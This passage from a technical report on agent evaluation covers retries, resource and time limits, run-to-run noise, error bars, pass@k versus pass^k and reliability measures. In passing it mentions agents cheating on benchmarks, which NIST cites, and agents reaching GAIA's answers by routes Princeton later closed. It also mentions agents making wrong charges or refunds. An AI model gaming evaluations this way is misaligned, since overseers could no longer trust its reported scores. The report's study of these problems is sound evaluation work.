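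The final line of the record covers execution settings, such as the number of simultaneous trials, which should only change how fast the run finishes. *AgentCompass* distinguishes these from settings that change what the agent does. An evaluator can change an execution setting halfway through a run and keep the earlier results.

This distinction holds only if the trials do not compete for resources. If 32 trials share one machine's memory, or a busy model server slows every reply while a ten-minute limit is running, the number of simultaneous trials affects what the agents can finish. The evaluator then has to treat that number as part of the test conditions.

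Logs are easier to compare if all agents use the same format. Harbor's format, ATIF, gives every step a number, a source and fields for tool calls, observations, token counts and costs. Harbor converts the logs of Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and several other harnesses into ATIF, and a validator catches errors such as missing fields. Conversion loses some details specific to each harness, so an evaluator should keep the original log too. Loading an old trajectory into a new trial doesn't restore the environment. The agent sees the earlier conversation, but the files it created in the earlier trial are gone.

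### Retrying errors but not wrong answers

Long runs often break partway through. It is fair to repeat a trial that never started because the cloud provider had no free machine, but repeating one because the answer was wrong changes the measurement. If an agent has a 50% chance of success per trial, allowing one extra attempt after each failure raises its pass rate to 75%, which is its pass@2.

Starace's software therefore searched the logs for trials that had ended in an error or never run, and repeated only those, not trials that had ended in a wrong answer. Even so, 348 of the 6,255 planned trials never finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty level were incomplete. Some of the repeated trials ran under a new rule that cut off the oldest tool results when the context grew too long. Trials that had finished before Starace added this rule were not repeated,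 so some retries used a slightly different harness from the earlier trials.

Some errors are harder to classify because the agent causes them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of trials, gives a wrong answer in 30%, and crashes its container in the other 20% by loading a huge file. The treatment of the crashes determines the score:

| Treatment of crashes | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% |
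| Retry up to twice | 62% |
| Leave out | 62.5% |

The two higher figures are better estimates of the agent's ability if the machine was faulty, but 50% is the right figure if a real user's computer would have crashed too. Harbor lets an evaluator limit automatic retries to named errors, such as a failure to start the environment. Limiting retries to startup failures is a sensible default, because the agent can't have caused an error that happened before it began. Someone has to check the cause of later errors, and the report should include the number of errors so readers can recalculate the score.

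### Live and recorded websites

Pinning software versions doesn't keep the environment fixed if the agent works on the public internet. HAL's web benchmarks include Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate real sites. An online shop can redesign its menu between two trials, block automated visitors or sell out of the product in the task. Anthropic notes that the correct answers to research questions also shift as the reference material changes.

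Evaluators can instead host their own copies of websites, as WebArena does, and reset them after each trial. This gives every agent the same pages, but it limits the test to the few sites that someone has rebuilt. Recording a site's responses and replaying them takes less work. Replay works well for reading articles but badly when an agent types a search that nobody made during the recording, because there is no response to return.

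Whether to test on fixed or live pages depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking whether yesterday's update broke the agent needs pages that stay the same. A company that wants to know whether its agent copes with real sites has to include some live ones. It should run the agents it is comparing during the same hours, so that a change to a site affects all of them, and save the pages they visit, so that there is a record of the change.

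### What a run costs

Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials for about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, costs ranged from about $0.12 per trial on SWE-bench Verified to about $20 per task for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.

Long trials are expensive because a simple harness sends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the total input after n steps is

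k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and every call resends the earlier steps, a 40-step trial sends 820,000 tokens and an 80-step trial sends 3.24 million. At the September 2025 prices that HAL used, this input would cost $12.30 and $48.60 with Claude Opus 4.1, but $0.08 and $0.32 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Summarizing old steps reduces the cost, as do providers' discounts for text they have already processed. Output tokens, rented machines and LLM judges add to it.

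Published costs should include a date and an explanation of how they were calculated. Starace calculated costs from the token counts in the logs and warns that the result differs from the amount the providers billed. When a trial is regraded, Harbor copies the original cost into the new record, so adding up both records would count the same spending twice.

Running trials in parallel saves time but not tokens. Harbor's developers run up to 100 trials at once from a laptop, because the containers run in the cloud and the laptop mostly waits for replies.

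### Official guidance

Government guidance for agent evaluations is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results, and covers agents as well as language models. Comments closed on March 31. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, a four-stage method for designing tests of any AI system around an organisation's goals.

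NIST bases its most specific advice about agents on cheating it found itself. It recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in tasks, put clear rules in the prompt and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use, including, for example, whether an agent working on a security task may search the web.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has mainly published tools. It released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024, and in June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which collects the methods it developed while testing frontier systems. AISI also describes a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries worked towards common practices for testing agents.

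In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also recommends that evaluators document every change to the procedure and its effect on the results. The guide does not cover agent evaluations because they raise further questions about harness design and sandboxes. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's example protocol and two research papers.

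The same guide notes a stronger requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which model evaluations must demonstrate reproducibility. It is unclear how much reproducibility an evaluator can promise for an agent that uses a hosted model.

### What can be repeated exactly

A later evaluator can repeat some parts of an evaluation exactly. Task packages with the same digest contain the same files. A fixed test script should give the same saved files the same grade if it does not depend on the date, the network or chance. Evaluators can also recreate simulated worlds. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) uses 37 kinds of grid-world task at four levels of difficulty, with 25 fixed random seeds for each task at each level. Every agent therefore faces the same 3,700 starting situations, which anyone can regenerate from the published code.

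The agent's behaviour is harder to repeat. An evaluator can keep the weights of an open-weight model, but also has to record how they were compressed. *AgentCompass*, for example, tested a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-pro, which may not behave exactly like a more precise version. Even with the same weights, a repeated trial can take a different path because the model normally chooses its words partly at random.

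Evaluators cannot control changes to a hosted model. Starace used dated snapshots where providers offered them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no fixed version. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several providers, could by default answer requests for the same model with differently compressed versions.

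Evaluators can look for such changes by running a small set of tasks every week and comparing the results, although a small set will miss small changes. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it again. Evaluators can still use a new grader to score the saved trajectories and files, but they can't test how the model would have handled a corrected task. If a hosted LLM judge is withdrawn, they have to regrade the old trials with its replacement before comparing them with new ones.

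## How far computing resources and chance move a score

An agent's score can rise because its container had more memory, or because the evaluator happened to record one of its better runs. Either effect can be as large as the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Six resource settings for one agent

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how computing resources affect scores. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

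The benchmark specifies one amount of memory and processors for each task, but the software that runs containers requires both an amount to reserve for the container and a limit at which to kill it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's figure, so a task with 4 GB of memory could lose its container if it briefly needed slightly more. The company that ran the containers for the official leaderboard allowed such spikes.

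Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from this strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

As resources increased to three times the specification, crashes became much rarer but the score hardly changed. Most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit were not on their way to a correct solution anyway. Above that level, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that the extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large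 packages or running memory-hungry test suites.

In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which describes statistically how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which of two models solves the task.

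The effect went in the same direction for Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of about 5 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when the evaluators removed both the memory limit and the agent's time limit. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks.

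Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of all failed trials had run out of time, from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. With up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Much of the apparent difference in capability between harnesses therefore came from their speed.

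### Noise to remove or part of the test

Some evaluators regard resource limits as noise, because a benchmark score is supposed to measure the agent and a container crash during a brief memory spike reveals little about it. Slow replies from the model's server also use up the agent's allotted time, so an outside evaluator with an overloaded connection may record a lower score than the model's developer does. On this view, an evaluator should raise the limits until they stop affecting the score.

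For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method and ran the tasks with ample time, processors and memory, then chose settings for each that did not change the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every current model solved in all five trials and two with public solutions.

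Scores from version 3.0 are not comparable with those from 4.0 because new limits change the test. Evaluators can now tell from the version number what to do after an update. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved trials, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

The opposing view is that resource limits are part of the task, because memory and time are limited in real work and finding a lean solution is a useful skill. Anthropic accepts that tight limits favor efficient agents, that generous limits favor agents that exploit whatever is available, and that both are legitimate things to test. Resources can also change which methods an agent tries. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tasks for coding agents, agents with access to a graphics processor could train a control policy.

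Generous limits can also hide large differences in token use. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues take a middle position, raising a limit only if the reference solution or the tests barely fitted within it, and aiming for at least 1.5 times what those needed. This keeps the task about as hard as its author intended. The choice between this minimum and a generous limit greatly affects scores. When Buchanan and colleagues changed only the memory on the tasks gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism, average pass rates rose slightly, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. By contrast, agents in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* solved both tasks reliably once the limits were gone.

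The two views conflict less if evaluators separate failures the agent caused from failures it did not. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by a failed connection to the model or a cancelled machine, but counts runs in which the agent's own program exhausts the memory. This rule is sensible when the memory limit is public, applies equally to every agent and leaves ample room for a known solution. If the reference solution barely fits, it is better to treat a crash as noise.

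Applying the rule takes care, because evaluators may have to classify many trials. Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of their trials as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents failed. They also conclude that any single budget limit is arbitrary. In their tests, GLM-5.1 solved many tasks with a small budget, while GPT-5.4 reached a similarly high level only by using more tokens. Reporting scores at both a tight and a generous limit would avoid having to choose one.

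### Running the same agent again

Scores also vary when the setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

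The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, rounding errors and the way servers batch requests cause small differences between runs. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting.

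Small differences can grow because each step depends on the earlier ones. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django handles pages of results. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, after which it planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

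Results vary most on tasks that the agent can only just do. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, while the other 16 varied. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points because many of these changes cancelled out.

Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured the effect. It recommends spreading repeated runs over different times of day and several days.

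### Error bars for tasks and runs

Suppose an agent has a chance p of solving a given task, and p differs between tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the score on each question into a fixed average and a random part. For an average score over n tasks with k trials each, this gives

```
Var(mean) = V_tasks / n  +  V_runs / (n × k)

V_tasks = variance of p between tasks
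V_runs  = average of p(1 − p) over the tasks
```

The first term reflects the choice of tasks, since a different set of 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. The second reflects chance within each trial, and it is the only one that shrinks with more trials per task.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results give realistic values for V_runs and V_tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies V_runs = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, so V_tasks is also about 0.11. The table shows the resulting standard errors, the typical distances between a measured score and the true one.

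| Trials per task | Error for these 500 tasks | Error for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

Which column applies depends on the claim. In AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to define which accuracy they mean. According to ExecutiveGov, "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to a broader population of similar questions. A developer checking whether an update helped on the same tasks can use the smaller error, but a buyer who wants to know how the agent will do on other repositories needs the larger one. Running the same 500 tasks a hundred times would not bring that larger error below 1.5 points.

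When an agent attempts each of 500 tasks ten times, the error calculation should treat each task's ten trials as one group. A common mistake, which the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for evaluations, warns against, is to treat the 5,000 trials as independent results. That would give an error of 0.7 points, less than half the correct value of 1.6 when the score is used to estimate performance on all tasks of this kind.

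### Detecting a 3-point gap

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so much of the variation between tasks drops out of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they give a more precise result at no extra cost. If the two agents have the same V_runs, the variance of the gap between them is

```
Var(gap) = V_gap / n  +  2 × V_runs / (n × k)
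```

where V_gap is the variance, from task to task, of the true difference between the agents. For a claim about these particular tasks, the evaluator can drop the first term.

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. To meet it, the gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a 3-point gap, the number of trials each agent needs is therefore

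n × k = 2 × V_runs × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,960

with V_runs = 0.1125, the unrounded value from above. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, that means four trials per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks it means about 22, and on the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4 about 31. At roughly $20 per trial, the price of running Claude Opus 5 there in one harness, 1,960 trials would cost almost $40,000 for a single agent.

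Halving the score gap to be detected quadruples the number of trials needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, detecting a 2-point gap takes about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36.

A claim about other tasks of the same kind is harder to support. If the true difference between two agents typically varies by 20 points from task to task, V_gap is 0.04, and 500 tasks would need 13 trials each. With fewer than about 350 tasks, no number of trials would be enough. Larger gaps are much easier to establish. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark with 65 scientific tasks and five trials per task, could separate 45 of its 55 pairs of agents.

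Researchers need still more runs to test a method that produces a different agent each time, such as one that writes its own skills or prompts. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that scores from repeated tests of one finished agent had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench. When they ran one method repeatedly, the true quality of the resulting agents had a standard deviation of up to 12.3 points across all the benchmarks.

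They also collected 171 published comparisons of such methods, in which the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only six of the 171 results were averages of more than one run, and none included an estimate of variance. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, a researcher would pick the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

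### At least one success, or success every time

An average score does not distinguish an agent that always solves half the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. The measures pass@k and pass^k do. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p,

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k     at least one of k trials succeeds
pass^k = p^k               all k trials succeed
```

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over the tasks. The order of the calculation matters. Suppose an agent solves one task every time and another half the time, so its success rates are 1.0 and 0.5. For k = 3,

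```
task by task            (1.0³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.56
from the average rate   0.75³             = 0.42
```

The first figure is correct. The second is wrong because it was calculated as if the agent were equally unreliable on both tasks, although it never fails one of them. The same assumption makes pass@3 too high, at 0.98 instead of 0.94.

In a real evaluation p is unknown, and raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k. Evaluators instead count combinations of trials. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials, then

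```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from m. With three successes in five trials, three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring the observed rate of 0.6 would give 0.36.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If a program can recognise a correct solution, as in some optimisation problems, a user can run the agent five times and keep a solution that works, so pass@5 is relevant. A company whose agent issues refunds can't let it try each one five times, so it cares more about pass^k.

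The share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k trials (pass@k) can be much higher than the share it solves in all k (pass^k). DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average trial, 52.9% at least once in five trials and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% in all five. It therefore succeeded or failed fairly consistently on most tasks, and its results varied more on the rest. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

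*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 trials on each of 507 customer-service and office tasks and graded the final state of the databases.

| Model | Average trial | All 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on an average trial and by 30 points when all 20 trials must succeed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but solved only about one in nine reliably.

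Strict measures such as pass^3 need many tasks, because a small benchmark could easily make an agent that reliably solves some tasks look as if it reliably solves none. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests agents on 119 Chinese chess positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 was 5.9%. In random samples of ten positions, its pass^3 was zero about half the time.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

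Repeated success is only one part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their study, which first appeared in February 2026, divides reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated trials give the same outcome, use similar steps and cost similar amounts.
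- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, with five runs per task. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster.

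They conclude that models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some were much more sensitive to rewording. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

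How the measures are defined affects how strongly they support this conclusion. For a task with an observed success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A high value is therefore good only when the success rate is also high. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which solves 16.7% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solves 50.3% has 0.55.

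The number of runs also affects consistency scores, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. An agent with a true success rate of 50% cannot get exactly half of five trials right, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. An error in the first version lowered scores instead, giving zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. Princeton has since corrected the error and closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers.

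The overall score is harder to interpret than its parts. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on the tracker, and about three quarters of the difference between the first and last agents comes from predictability. Predictability depends on accuracy, since an agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Robustness has little room to improve, because every agent scores at least 0.84.

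The consistency results support the study's conclusion most clearly. The most accurate agent solves 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.77 for consistency, barely more than the 0.76 of an agent that solves 27.6%. Still, the study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Li, Ko and colleagues also found that strong models can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success, and a trend across all models can hide these differences.

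### Reading a small lead

Leaderboards often print a margin of error beside each score, usually a 95% interval. A reader can combine the margins of two agents, m₁ and m₂, to judge the gap between them:

margin for the gap = √(m₁² + m₂²)

If the lead is smaller than this, the reader should treat the two agents as tied. This rule is somewhat too cautious when both agents attempted the same tasks and the margins include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks; a paired analysis would be better in that case. If a leaderboard gives no margins and each agent ran once on about 500 tasks, a lead of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

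The reader should then check whether both agents had the same task version, memory and time limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the settings are documented and matched. In its experiment, moderate changes in resources moved the score by just under 2 points, in addition to variation from chance. When the settings are unknown, it is reasonable to add 2 points to the margin, although very tight limits can have a larger effect.

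By this rule, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the harness determines which one scores higher. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so even under matched settings a lead has to exceed 2.8 points to count, and neither model leads by more than 2.2. A buyer would do better to choose between them on cost, speed or how often they succeed on every attempt at a task.
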